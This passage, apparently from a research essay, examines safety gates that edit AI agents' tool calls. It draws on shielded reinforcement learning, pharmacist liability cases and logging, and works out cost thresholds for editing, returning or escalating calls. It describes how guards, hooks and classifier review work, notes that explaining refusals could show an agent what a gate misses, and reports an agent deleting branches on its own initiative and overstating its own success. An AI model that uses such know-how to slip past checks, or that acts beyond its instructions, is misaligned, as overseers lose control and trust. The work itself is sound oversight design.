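| Original action with the reward | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Original action with a penalty | −1 | 1 | Whole units |
| Replacement with the reward | 0 (never updated) | 1 | Whole units |
| Both of the last two | −1 | 1 | Whole units |

With the first record, the learner has no reason to stop sending cents, because the shield makes both actions equally successful. With the third, it learns that whole units work but nothing about cents. It gets the right answer here only because its estimate for cents started low. If the estimate had started at 5, the learner would keep proposing cents, the shield would keep converting them, and the estimate would never fall.

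The penalty fixes this only if the shield is right. If a customer is owed 8,900 and the shield wrongly cuts the refund to 89.00, the penalty will train the learner to avoid the correct amount. Hospitals in the Japanese cancer-drug audit left the prescription unchanged after about a quarter of pharmacists' queries. If a gate had a similar rate of false alarms, about a quarter of its penalties would train the learner to avoid correct actions.

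Krasowski and colleagues compared the four records on a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. Storing the original action with a penalty gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions by the safety layer. It also beat the average for learners trained without a safety layer. Storing the replacement, with or without the penalty, helped only when the layer chose the safe action closest to the original. When the layer picked a safe action at random, both records made performance worse, perhaps because a random action is rarely a good example to follow.

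Language-model agents produce similar records. After a hidden edit, a record that keeps the agent's original call resembles $(a, r)$, and one that overwrites it resembles $(a', r)$. A model later trained to imitate the calls in successful sessions would learn to send cents from the first kind of record and whole units from the second. Overwriting can confuse an agent during a session, as it did in the LangChain case, but it could produce better training data if the edit was right. A developer can avoid choosing between the two by storing the original call, the edited call and the reason for the edit separately.

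### Taking the shield away

Alshiekh and colleagues warned that the shield has to stay on after training. A learner that gets the ordinary reward for unsafe actions may keep proposing them, and even penalizing them doesn't guarantee that it will stop.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later measured the problem in the computer game Snake, where two snakes compete for apples and a snake that crashes loses. The shield blocked risky turns, and in some versions the learner also lost 100 points for each blocked turn. After training, each learner played 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it.

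| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with a penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with a penalty | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, it made little difference how the learner had trained. With the shield off, the learner that had trained without one did best, presumably because it had learned from its many crashes. Adding a penalty to the strict shield closed a little under half of the gap. The researchers suggest that the penalties were hard to learn from because they applied to turns that might lead to a crash several moves later, not to the crash itself.

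Recent work on robots and drones mostly agrees. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a learner trained with only a safety filter performed well with the filter on and much worse without it. A learner that also received a safety-related reward still reached its goal after the researchers removed the filter. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated drone that learned to fly well with its safety layer but did not learn the safety limit, so the layer had to stay on.

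*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports the largest failure. Three moving agents had to avoid each other and four obstacles. After the filter was removed, agents trained with one learning algorithm collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes, and agents trained with another collided in 8.0 per cent. The paper attributes the failure to "action aliasing", in which several proposed actions lead to the same filtered action, so the learner can't tell them apart. The same thing happened to the refund learner under the first record.

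The remedy was an extra training step in which the learner imitates a controller whose actions have already passed through the filter. After this step, the three agents had no collisions without the filter. The policies were less reliable with 16 agents, a number none had trained with. They had collisions in 2 to 13 per cent of episodes, compared with every episode for policies trained without the extra step.

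*CALOS* (2026) shows that protection can help an agent learn. Its drone controllers trained with a safety layer, and with the layer off they strayed 55 to 74 per cent less from their intended path than a controller that had trained without one. The researchers think this is because the layer kept the drone out of positions it could not recover from, so all of its practice was useful.

Other researchers plan to keep the shield on permanently. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots train and operate with the same filter and learn to choose strategies that it seldom needs to override. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no safety violations during training on two tasks with its strictest filter. On one of them, the learner also earned more reward than learners trained without a filter. Whether the agent could manage alone may matter little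 if the gate will always be there, but it matters more if the operator later replaces the gate, moves the agent to a tool the gate doesn't cover, or has a gate that sometimes crashes and lets calls through.

These results apply only loosely to language-model agents. A drone's shield can calculate which movements are unsafe, while a gate often has to guess what a customer is owed. But a gate can give a reason in words, whereas a penalty is only a number. A junior doctor in Chu and colleagues' focus group complained about bare error rates for the same reason: "It doesn't say anything, and you can't learn from it." Including the gate's reason in the training record might teach a language model more than a penalty could, but none of these experiments tested that.

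An operator can check whether an agent has learned without switching the gate off. If the log keeps every original call, the operator can count how many the gate corrected before and after adding a note or retraining the model. To avoid the weakness of the Portsmouth project, the operator should leave some sessions on the old version during the same weeks, because easier refunds could also reduce the number of corrections.

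## Who is responsible for an action that was changed before it ran?

Suppose the gate silently changes the refund of 8,900 to 89.00, and the shop later finds that it owed the customer only 40.00. The agent proposed a different amount, and nobody at the shop approved 89.00. The person who wrote the gate's rule chose a formula months earlier and has never heard of this order. So neither the shop's staff nor the rule's author decided to pay this customer 89.00.

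Courts have settled similar disputes over prescriptions. Pharmacists have lost cases both after guessing what a doctor wanted and after supplying exactly what the doctor wrote.

### Pharmacists who guessed

The case most like a silent edit is *Lou v. Smith* (Hickman, 1985), from Arkansas. Paul Lou, a pharmacist with twelve years' experience, received a prescription for 1 mg of Reglan, a nausea medicine, four times a day. He had only 10 mg tablets. He assumed that the prescription was for an adult and that the doctor had made an error, so he changed the 1 to a 10. The patient was a four-month-old girl. She had a severe reaction and went to hospital, but survived, apparently without permanent injury. Her family sued Lou and his employer, and Lou lost his appeal against the trial court's judgment.

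Lou changed a strange order into an ordinary adult one that happened to fit the tablets on the shelf. A gate that adjusts unusual values until they look normal can make the same mistake if it lacks the fact that explains them.

In *Prendergast v Sam & Dee Ltd* (1989), an English Court of Appeal case, a doctor had prescribed inhalers, asthma tablets and the antibiotic Amoxil for a man with asthma and a chest infection. The pharmacist read "Amoxil" as "Daonil", a drug that lowers blood sugar in people with diabetes, and may not have realised that he was guessing. The patient did not have diabetes, and the large dose left him with permanent brain damage.

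The rest of the prescription should have made the pharmacist doubt that reading. *Importance of legible prescriptions* (Mullan, 1989) lists the clues that the doctor's lawyer relied on. The strength was right for Amoxil and wrong for Daonil. Patients usually took Daonil once a day, not three times, and rarely for only seven days. Prescribing drugs for asthma and diabetes together would have been unusual. Diabetes drugs were free under the NHS, but this patient had not claimed free treatment.

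The court held the pharmacist 75 per cent responsible and the doctor 25 per cent. The doctor's lawyer had argued that the pharmacist's mistake was so obvious that the bad handwriting no longer counted as a cause of the injury. The court rejected this because a doctor has to write clearly enough to allow for mistakes by a busy pharmacist, and it was foreseeable that someone would misread this word.

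British pharmacists already had to check with the prescriber if they were uncertain what was intended, as the health minister, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament (Hansard, 1984). But such a rule only helps if the pharmacist notices the uncertainty. Similarly, a gate that matches a misspelt customer name to the closest one in a database needs to compare the result with the rest of the order, because the name alone may look like a good match.

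### Pharmacists who supplied what the doctor wrote

A pharmacist who fills a prescription as written can still be liable for the harm it causes. *The Pharmacist's Liability in the Tort of Negligence and Product Liability Law* (Byrne, 2012) describes the English case Dwyer v Rodrick, in which a doctor prescribed an overdose of a migraine drug and the pharmacist supplied it unchanged. The patient developed gangrene and lost toes. The pharmacist bore 40 per cent of the liability for failing to query the dose, and the doctor bore 60 per cent.

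In a case about suppositories, an American court assigned the pharmacist an even larger share, 65 per cent. *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), a legal commentary on the case, reports that the court held that a pharmacist can be negligent even after filling a prescription correctly. According to Byrne, the court rejected the pharmacy's argument that it was "no more than a warehouse for drugs". The commentary points out that the English and American courts both gave the pharmacist a large share even though they described the pharmacist's responsibility as secondary to the doctor's.

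Keith (2006), in *Horton v Evans & Anor*, gives a much fuller account of how a doubtful order can be filled without question. Cathy Horton, a lawyer in England, took 0.5 mg of the steroid dexamethasone a day for a hormone deficiency. In July 2001 her doctor mistakenly prescribed 4 mg tablets and did not state how many to take. The pharmacist noticed that the strength was eight times that of her seven previous supplies. He looked up the usual range, 0.5 to 10 mg a day, and supplied the drug without asking anyone.

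Keith accepted that checking the range might have been enough for a new patient. But the large increase in Horton's dose raised the question of whether the doctor had meant to prescribe this strength. Under the pharmacy's own manual, staff had to query any such change with the patient or the prescriber. Keith therefore held the pharmacy liable. Similarly, a refund of 8,900 may be within a limit of 10,000 and still be worth querying if the shop has never refunded more than 200.

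The pharmacist also made a change of his own, supplying about twice as many 2 mg tablets because British pharmacies could not get 4 mg ones. Keith found that the pharmacist had probably explained this to the nanny who collected them, but she never told Horton, who went on taking one a day. A gate's disclosure can fail in the same way if it reports an edit to one agent and a different agent that was not told writes to the customer.

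The label then misled a second doctor. While visiting the United States, Horton asked a doctor there for a repeat prescription. The label showed 55 tablets of 2 mg, and the doctor probably understood from Horton that they were four weeks' supply. That works out at

$$\frac{55 \times 2\text{ mg}}{28\text{ days}} \approx 3.9\text{ mg a day}$$

The doctor prescribed 4 mg tablets. Horton took one a day for about three months and became seriously ill, with severe psychiatric symptoms. The experts agreed that the earlier month on 2 mg would probably have done no harm by itself. The pharmacy was still responsible, because the pharmacist should have foreseen that another doctor might rely on the label. An operator should likewise expect that others may rely on an agent's records. If the log shows a wrong refund as normal, a second agent may use it to decide what the customer gets next time.

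Asking would have helped only if the pharmacist had asked the right question. The prescription did not state how many tablets to take, so he could have called the doctor only about that. Keith concluded that the doctor would have answered "one a day" and the mistake about the strength would have gone uncorrected. An employee who sees only "Do you approve this refund?" may give a similarly useless answer. A prompt that included the fact that the customer paid only 89.00 would be more useful.

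| Case | What the pharmacist did | How the court divided responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Lou v. Smith | Changed 1 mg to 10 mg | No division with the doctor reported |
| Prendergast v Sam and Dee | Misread the drug's name | Pharmacist 75%, doctor 25% |
| Dwyer v Rodrick | Supplied an overdose as written | Pharmacist 40%, doctor 60% |
| Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy | Supplied the drug as written | Pharmacist 65% |
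| Horton v Evans | Supplied an unexplained increase in strength | Pharmacy liable; the doctor had already settled |

These percentages show that a pharmacist can be liable either for guessing or for supplying a doubtful order. They don't show that guessing is worse, because the cases differ in their facts and come from different legal systems.

Some courts expect less of pharmacists. The New York Appellate Digest summarises a case about a patient who died of an overdose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid. The court held that a pharmacist must fill the prescription accurately, but need not inquire further unless the patient clearly should not take the drug. It also gave weight to whether the pharmacist had undertaken to exercise independent judgement. Byrne describes a North Carolina case in which, similarly, a pharmacist had no general duty to warn patients, but one who chose to give advice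 had to give it correctly. A company selling a gate that rewrites an agent's decisions could hardly argue that it only passes them on.

### When a hook changes a call after review

An approval covers the call the reviewer saw. If a reviewer approves call $a$ and a hook then applies an edit $h$, the call that runs is $h(a)$. The reviewer has approved that call only if $h(a) = a$ or they knew about the edit and accepted it.

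In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier usually does the safety review. If a hook changes a call after that review, auto mode can deny the call unless the hook returns "allow" along with its edit. When the hook does return "allow", the developer who wrote it effectively vouches for the new version.

A denial in auto mode triggers a PermissionDenied event. According to Anthropic, a hook that responds to this event can tell Claude that it may retry the denied call. Claude Code ignores this response if the classifier produced no verdict.

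Permission to retry may not be enough. If Claude sends 8,900 again, the hook will change it again. If Claude sends 89.00, the hook has nothing to change, so the classifier reviews the same call that runs. But Claude can do this only if it knows the corrected amount, so the developer has to disclose the edit.

It may also be unclear whose edit it was. A Claude Code user can install hooks for all their projects, a colleague can add hooks to a shared project, an administrator can impose them on the whole organisation, and plugins can include their own. Hooks from all these sources apply together, so a developer's action may be edited by a hook they have never read. Administrators can block hooks from users, projects and most plugins, but users can't switch off hooks that administrators impose. It would be unfair to blame a developer for a mandatory hook's edit if they couldn't prevent it.

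### What a record of an edit should contain

Records settled several disputed facts in the Horton case. Her doctor claimed she had told him she took 4 mg a day. Shortly before the trial, the pharmacy disclosed pages from its prescriptions book showing that he had already prescribed her 0.5 mg tablets a month earlier, which undermined his account. Horton had forgotten that earlier prescription. When she looked at the pharmacy's computer record in 2002, it listed the drugs but not the prescribers, so she didn't realise that one of the earlier entries was his.

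To reconstruct an edited action, an investigator would need at least six pieces of information.

| Item | Example for the refund | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Original call | Refund 8,900 on order A-1042 | Whether the agent made an error |
| Changed call | Refund 89.00 on order A-1042 | Whether the gate's correction was right |
| Rule applied | Refund cap, version 7 | Why the gate made the change |
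| Owner of the rule | The head of payments | Who can explain or correct the rule |
| Who was told, and when | The agent, after payment | Who had a chance to object |
| What ran | The payment provider confirmed 89.00 | What actually happened to the money |

The last item can differ from the changed call because the payment provider might reject the refund, or a second gate might edit it again. The rule's version also matters, because someone may have rewritten the rule since the refund. Claude Code can trigger a hook when a configuration file changes during a session, which a developer could use to log such changes.

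An incomplete record can lead an investigator to blame the wrong part of the system. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents with its agents, including one in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches of a software project. Anthropic attributes the incidents it describes to the model taking initiative that the user hadn't intended. If a gate had rewritten the agent's action in one of those incidents and the system had recorded only the rewritten version, an investigator could easily have blamed the model for the gate's mistake.

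Tallam's architecture covers much of the list. Its tamper-evident records name the policy clause behind a Modify and link each decision to what the network, identity, endpoint and data controls did to carry it out, so an investigator can trace what ran. Tallam could reconstruct the evidence in every trial of the core software, but leaves an evaluation with live agents to future work.

Tallam also keeps track of who delegated authority to whom. For example, a person might delegate to a planning agent, which delegates to another agent that carries out the plan. If $C_i$ is the set of things that member $i$ of the chain may do, the last agent's authority is

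$$A = C_1 \cap C_2 \cap \cdots \cap C_n$$

This establishes whether the agent was allowed to issue refunds. It may not identify who wrote the rule that changed the amount, because that person may not have delegated anything to the agent. An operator would have to keep a separate list of who owns each policy clause, and should also record whether anyone told the agent about the edit.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, review 71 works on recording what agents do. They represent a run as a graph whose nodes include the arguments an agent generates and the tool calls it makes. An operator could store the original and changed arguments as two nodes, with a link showing that the second came from the first. But the node types in their definition don't include a gate's rule or its owner, so the operator would have to add both.

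Wang and colleagues also distinguish between what influenced a decision and what justified it. This matters for edits because a log can prove that the refund cap produced 89.00 without showing that the customer was owed that amount. To check that, the investigator would need the order and warehouse records that the gate used.

The people who run the gate often also control its log, which they may have a reason to alter after an expensive mistake. The survey found few reports of records protected against tampering, and none of the benchmarks it catalogued tests the complete chain from evidence to action. The researchers gathered papers by following citations from fifteen starting works, so the survey isn't exhaustive.

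Even an accurate transcript may not show what the user was told. In Claude Code, a hook can replace the text of Claude's messages on the user's screen while the transcript keeps the original. If Claude wrote that the refund was 89.00 and a hook altered or removed that sentence, the transcript would still suggest that the user had been told the amount.

Keeping the original call can also defeat the purpose of the edit. If a gate removes a customer's bank details from a request, a log of the original request will still contain them. Claude Code has a similar problem with blocked prompts, because by default it writes the blocked text to the session's transcript. A hook can leave the text out of the block message, but copies may remain in other local files. An operator could keep sensitive originals in a separate log that only investigators can open.

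### Who answers for the result

A doctor who writes a dangerous prescription may have to pay damages or lose their licence, and can explain what they meant and be questioned about it. An agent has no money or licence to lose. It can explain its action, but it bases the explanation on a record that the gate may have altered. If the gate overwrote 8,900 with 89.00 and someone asked the agent why it chose 89.00, the agent might invent a reason for a choice it never made.

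That leaves the people who wrote the gate's rules, the people who deployed the agent and the gate, and the principal. One company may fill all three roles, but suppose the shop hired a contractor to set up its support agent and bought the gate from a vendor. If the vendor's rule divided every large amount by 100, including a refund that should have been 8,900, the vendor would be most responsible. If the rule was sound but the contractor never connected the warehouse's records, the contractor would be largely to blame for a missed partial return. And if the shop's manager had approved a policy of always refunding the full price, the shop could hardly expect the others to pay for the result.

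More than one party can be at fault. In the Prendergast case, the doctor remained partly responsible for his handwriting even though a careful pharmacist would have caught the problem. By the same reasoning, a contractor who leaves the currency unit out of a tool's description should still be held responsible even if the gate ought to have noticed the error, and the vendor should be held responsible for a bad correction even if the agent's original call was wrong.

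The comparison with pharmacists is weaker for employer liability. The pharmacy in the Horton case was liable for its employee's negligence, but a gate is not an employee and can't be negligent. A claimant would probably have to show that some person or company was careless in writing, testing or installing it. The pharmacist's failure to follow the pharmacy's manual also counted against the pharmacy. An operator that promises human review of unusual refunds in its written policy could have the same problem if its gate silently edits them.

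None of these cases involved software that edits an AI agent's calls, so they don't show how a court would divide the loss. The recording standards that Wang and colleagues draw on don't settle this either. One of them, PROV-DM (2013), from the web standards body W3C, includes a way to record who was responsible for an activity, but it doesn't determine who that should be.

A shop and its suppliers can settle part of the question in a contract. For example, the vendor could agree to pay for errors in converting units, and the shop for errors caused by missing order records. They would still need a log showing which kind of error occurred.

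## Which errors should a gate edit, send back or refer to a person?

An operator that may have to pay for its gate's mistakes can estimate them in advance and compare them with the cost of asking. Suppose the gate has stopped a call and has an edit ready. Let $q$ be the probability that the edited call is what the principal wanted, $L$ the loss if it isn't, and $c$ the cost of asking a person, including the wait. If the person always gives the right answer, a silent edit is cheaper only when

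$$(1 - q)L < c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

For the refund, suppose that a wrong edit costs the shop 400 on average, including the money, complaints and lost customers, and that asking an employee costs 3. (All the costs and probabilities for the shop are invented.) The threshold is then $1 - 3/400 = 0.9925$, so editing is worthwhile only if at most 3 edits in 400 are wrong. If a wrong edit cost only the 49.00 overpaid on a partial return, the threshold would be about 0.94.

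Disclosing edits lowers the threshold. If telling the agent or the shop's staff lets them reverse 80 per cent of wrong edits at negligible cost, the average loss from a wrong edit falls from 400 to 80. Human error also lowers the threshold. If an employee answers wrongly 1 per cent of the time, and each wrong answer also loses 400, the average cost of asking rises from 3 to 7.

| | Person is always right | Person is wrong 1% of the time |
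|---|---|---|
| Silent edit is cheaper than asking if $q$ exceeds | 0.9925 | 0.9825 |
| Disclosed edit is cheaper than asking if $q$ exceeds | 0.9625 | 0.9125 |

Returning the call to the agent costs $a + eL$, where $a$ is the cost of another attempt and $e$ is the probability that the agent's new call is wrong and gets past the gate. If $a$ is 0.05 and $e$ is 1 per cent, the total is 4.05, less than the 7 for asking a fallible employee. If $e$ is 5 per cent, the total is 20.05. The choice between the agent and a person therefore depends mostly on whether the agent can find the missing fact.

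### Where the rule comes from

Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied this kind of reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. At a low probability it did nothing, at a medium one it asked, and at a high one it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The two thresholds depended on the value of each outcome, and users could set them directly.

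A gate also needs a lower threshold for the chance of error, above which it asks about a call instead of allowing it. If the shop owes a refund of 89.00 and the gate allows one of 8,900, the shop loses 8,811. If a reliable answer costs 3, asking is worthwhile when the chance of such an error is above 3 in 8,811, or about 1 in 2,900. The gate should therefore ask about a refund this large even when the amount is almost certainly right.

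DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that $1 - c/L$ is the best threshold if the estimates of $q$ are accurate. They also tested whether language models follow this rule. Eight models made predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then chose between acting on the prediction and passing the case to a human. GPT-5-nano passed half of its cases to a human when its information was about 91 per cent accurate, while GPT-5-mini did so at about 53 per cent. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for passing the case on, GPT-5-mini made the better choice only 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 87 per cent when they stated the penalties and let it reason for longer.

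An operator should therefore specify in the gate's rule how bad each outcome is and have ordinary code compare them. If a model is left to choose between editing and asking, it may apply a threshold that nobody set.

The cost of asking also varies over time. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one busy person. They count notifying the person, the answer and each period of delay as separate costs, and they assume that answers are correct. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the answer may arrive while it works. In simulations, a method that accounted for how the agents' questions delay one another cut costs by 18 to 31 per cent on average compared with three standard rules. For a gate, $c$ is therefore low when the agent can carry on with other customers and high when all its work depends on the answer.

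Sometimes it takes less effort to act and accept a correction than to ask first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that estimates how much an answer would improve its next action. When simulated users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, it often estimated no benefit from asking first. This supports disclosed edits, but only where a correction repairs the damage. The users in that test were correcting answers to questions, which is much easier than recovering a payment.

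### What the simple rule leaves out

The gate may have raised a false alarm, in which case even a sensible-looking edit replaces a correct call. To allow for this, let $f$ be the probability that a flagged call is really wrong, and $g$ the probability that the edit is right if so. Then

$$q = f \times g$$

With $f = 0.9$ and $g = 0.99$, $q$ is 0.891, which is below every threshold in the table above. An operator who tests only how well the gate repairs faulty calls will measure $g$ and overestimate $q$.

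$f$ can be far below 0.9, because most calls are fine. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested eleven guards, which are models that classify calls as safe or unsafe. One, TS-Guard, flagged 88 per cent of unsafe calls and 8 per cent of harmless ones. If 5 per cent of an agent's calls were unsafe, only about 37 per cent of the flagged calls would be unsafe. When the researchers rewrote the same calls as shell commands, TS-Guard flagged 29 per cent of the harmless ones, which would lower that share to about 15 per cent. A short program that converted the commands back to the usual format removed the problem. These guards look for attacks and harmful requests, but the same arithmetic applies to checks for honest mistakes.

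False alarms may also be most common where a wrong edit would do the most harm. In *StepGuard* (2026), 44 per cent of a guard's false alarms were harmless uses of sensitive tools. A second check helps a little. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a second model reviewed each flagged call, typically in under four seconds, and reduced the share of harmless tasks with a flagged call from 40.8 to 34.2 per cent.

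Returning a correct call to the agent can do damage too. *TACT-Bench* (2026) describes a guard that blocked an authorised call and never approved it in 101 harmless episodes, and the agent failed in 100 of them. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a condition for when interrupting an agent is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent would fail if left alone, $r$ the share of those failures that an interruption turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it ruins. Interrupting helps only if

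$$p > \frac{d}{r + d}$$

In a pilot of 50 simulated household tasks, $r$ was about 12 per cent and $d$ about 56 per cent, so interrupting would help only an agent that failed more than 82 per cent of the time. The agent in the pilot failed about 89 per cent of the time, and interrupting it helped slightly. On a set of questions that agents usually answered correctly, interruptions lowered one model's success rate by about 26 percentage points, even though the software that triggered them was very good at telling failures from successes. An operator could run a similar pilot before switching on a gate.

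Overconfidence is another problem, because the gate has to estimate $q$ itself. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents based on Gemini estimated that they had succeeded 77 per cent of the time, but the true rate was 22 per cent. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. A gate with this tendency would edit too many difficult calls and ask about too many simple ones. According to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), a model's stated confidence can help rank cases, but developers shouldn't read it as a probability without adjusting it against real results.

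The operator can measure $q$ by having a reviewer check past edits of the same type. If the reviewer finds no mistakes in $n$ edits, the error rate is probably below about $3/n$ (with 95 per cent confidence). Justifying a threshold of 0.9925 would therefore take 400 correct edits in a row, while the disclosed edit's threshold of 0.9625 would take 80. Few operators will have 400 checked examples of an unusual edit, so they have a practical reason to disclose edits even when the gate seems very accurate.

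The rule also treats each call separately, although agents repeat their errors. Suppose an agent is about to issue 20 refunds wrongly entered in cents, and each silent edit has a 0.995 probability of being right. The rule allows each edit because its expected loss is 2, compared with 3 for asking. But the 20 edits together have an expected loss of 40, and a note to the agent after the first might have prevented the other 19 errors and avoided 38 of that loss. The note helps only in that session unless someone stores it.

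Finally, disclosure reduces the loss only if someone can undo the edit. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever restores it must be able to do so without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A saved copy isn't always enough, because restoring it can erase work that a colleague has done since.

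Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on a five-level scale. Of the 203 outside the safest level, they put 115 in the least reversible one. These ratings are drafts, and when one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 stayed the same. If nobody can reverse a refund, the threshold for a disclosed edit returns to 0.9925. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a better model can't make an action easier to undo once it has run. The operator has to change the tool instead, for example by adding a way to cancel a payment.

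### Five kinds of edit

The next table applies the rule to five edits, using invented figures. Another attempt by the agent costs 0.05. Asking a person costs 3 and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a wrong answer. The last three columns show the expected cost of each response. The table leaves out silent edits because disclosing an edit can't cost more than hiding it if the notice is free.

| Edit | $q$ | Loss if wrong | Wrong edits reversed after notice | Agent's new call is wrong | Edit and disclose | Return to the agent | Ask a person |
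|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the format of a date | 0.999 | 50 | 80% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 3.50 |
| Mask an access key in an email | 0.99 | 20 | 90% | 1% | 0.02 | 0.25 | 3.20 |
| Lower a refund to a limit | 0.90 | 400 | 80% | 1% | 8.00 | 4.05 | 7.00 |
| Change a recipient | 0.95 | 2,000 | 0% | 3% | 100.00 | 60.05 | 23.00 |
| Move files to the Trash instead of deleting them | 0.90 | 20 | 90% | 5% | 0.20 | 1.05 | 3.20 |

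If a date has only one sensible reading, a gate should fix its format and disclose the edit. For an ambiguous date such as 03/04/2026, $q$ falls to about 0.5 and the expected cost of editing rises to 5.00, so the gate should return the call to the agent, which can check which date it meant. An ordinary program should do the conversion where possible. In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), agents' confidence matched their accuracy better when they used tools that give definite results, such as a code interpreter, than when they used web search.

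Masking a secret is also a good case for editing and disclosing. A leaked access key could be very expensive, but masking the key and refusing the call both prevent the leak, so the loss in the table is only the harm from masking something the recipient needed. If the agent doesn't know about the edit, it may tell the user that a supplier now has the key. The notice should include the fact that the gate removed an access key, but not the key itself.

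Some calls, such as logins, don't work without the secret. If the tool accepts tokens, the gate can replace the secret with one, as Tallam proposes. Otherwise, the gate should return the call to the agent with the name of the approved login method to use.

When an amount exceeds a limit, the gate should usually send the call back, because the limit is the most the agent may spend and often not the right amount. Sankar and colleagues describe an account that has used 60 units of a budget of 100. A program could lower a request for 70 to the remaining 40, but they allow this only if the task permits a smaller amount. Forty units might buy a smaller advertising campaign but not a machine part that costs 70.

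For the refund, the agent can reread the conversation to work out what the customer returned. If its second attempt is wrong more than about 1.7 per cent of the time, asking an employee is cheaper. Cutting the number of search results does little harm, so the gate can do that itself, as long as it tells the agent that the list is incomplete.

The gate should ask a person before changing a recipient. Waghmare and Sufi put sending content to outsiders in their least reversible class, even if the sender can later delete the message. A directory search may return the wrong person, and the agent may not know which Bob the user meant either. The question should show the recipient the agent chose next to the alternatives.

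With the figures in the table, referring an action to a person is the best option only if they answer wrongly less than about 3 per cent of the time. Anthropic's experiment with testers suggests that reviewers who click through prompts are wrong much more often, so the gate has to refer few enough questions that people read them.

For a destructive command, the right response depends on whether a recoverable version exists. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files. Moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is reasonable, but deleting it permanently is riskier. The ten models in the benchmark chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was made irreversible.

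However, every model stopped to ask less often when it had to carry out a task than when it judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. An operator therefore can't assume that a cautious-sounding agent will ask before it deletes something.

A gate can move the files to the Trash and tell the agent that they are still there and take up space. This edit does little harm if it is wrong, because it does less than the agent proposed. Horvitz also recommended that a program do less when it is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. But if the user wanted to get rid of confidential records, moving them to the Trash would leave them on the computer, and the agent would have to ask for permission to delete them.

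Many destructive commands have no safe substitute. If an agent tries to delete a database that has no backup, the gate should stop the call and ask a person. It shouldn't invent a different command, because it would then be guessing the user's goal as well as how to reach it.

### Objections to disclosing edits

Some edits seem too trivial to report. A notice is worthwhile only if its cost $n$ is less than the loss it is likely to prevent:

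$$n < (1 - q)\,\rho L$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of wrong edits that people or agents reverse once they know about them. If the gate removes a stray space that the tool would have ignored, the edit can't change the result, and logging it is enough. The operator should judge whether an edit is trivial by its effect, not its length. The gate can check an edit by converting the edited call back and comparing it with the original, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger did with their rewritten calls. This confirms that the edit lost no information, but not that the gate read an ambiguous date correctly.

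Disclosure also uses up the agent's context, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. Each notice stays in the record, so the model rereads it at every later step. For the date in the table, a notice is worth up to $0.001 \times 0.8 \times 50 = 0.04$. If the notice is 30 tokens long and the model reads it 100 times, at an invented price of 5 per million tokens, it costs 0.015, which is less than the notice may be worth. But hundreds of such notices could take up context needed for the task, and irrelevant text made agents finish less of their work in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

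The gate can combine repeated edits into one notice, such as "Changed 41 dates to the format this tool expects." It can also give detailed explanations only when the agent needs them. *AgentGuard* (2026) similarly loads only the safety instructions that apply to the action the agent is considering. If the same notice keeps appearing, the operator should correct the tool's description so that the agent stops making the error.

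A more serious worry is that notices might disrupt an agent that was doing a task well. In one condition that Vasudev and colleagues tested, the agent's action ran unchanged and the agent received only a warning that it was likely to fail. One model's success rate on the question set fell from 64 per cent to between 35 and 37 per cent. A notice disclosing an edit may be less disruptive, because it tells the agent what ran rather than predicting failure. An operator can test this by comparing the same edits with and without the notice, and should keep the wording factual.

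Explaining refusals in detail could also teach an agent what the gate misses. The guard in *StepGuard* blocks unsafe calls without revealing its reasoning.
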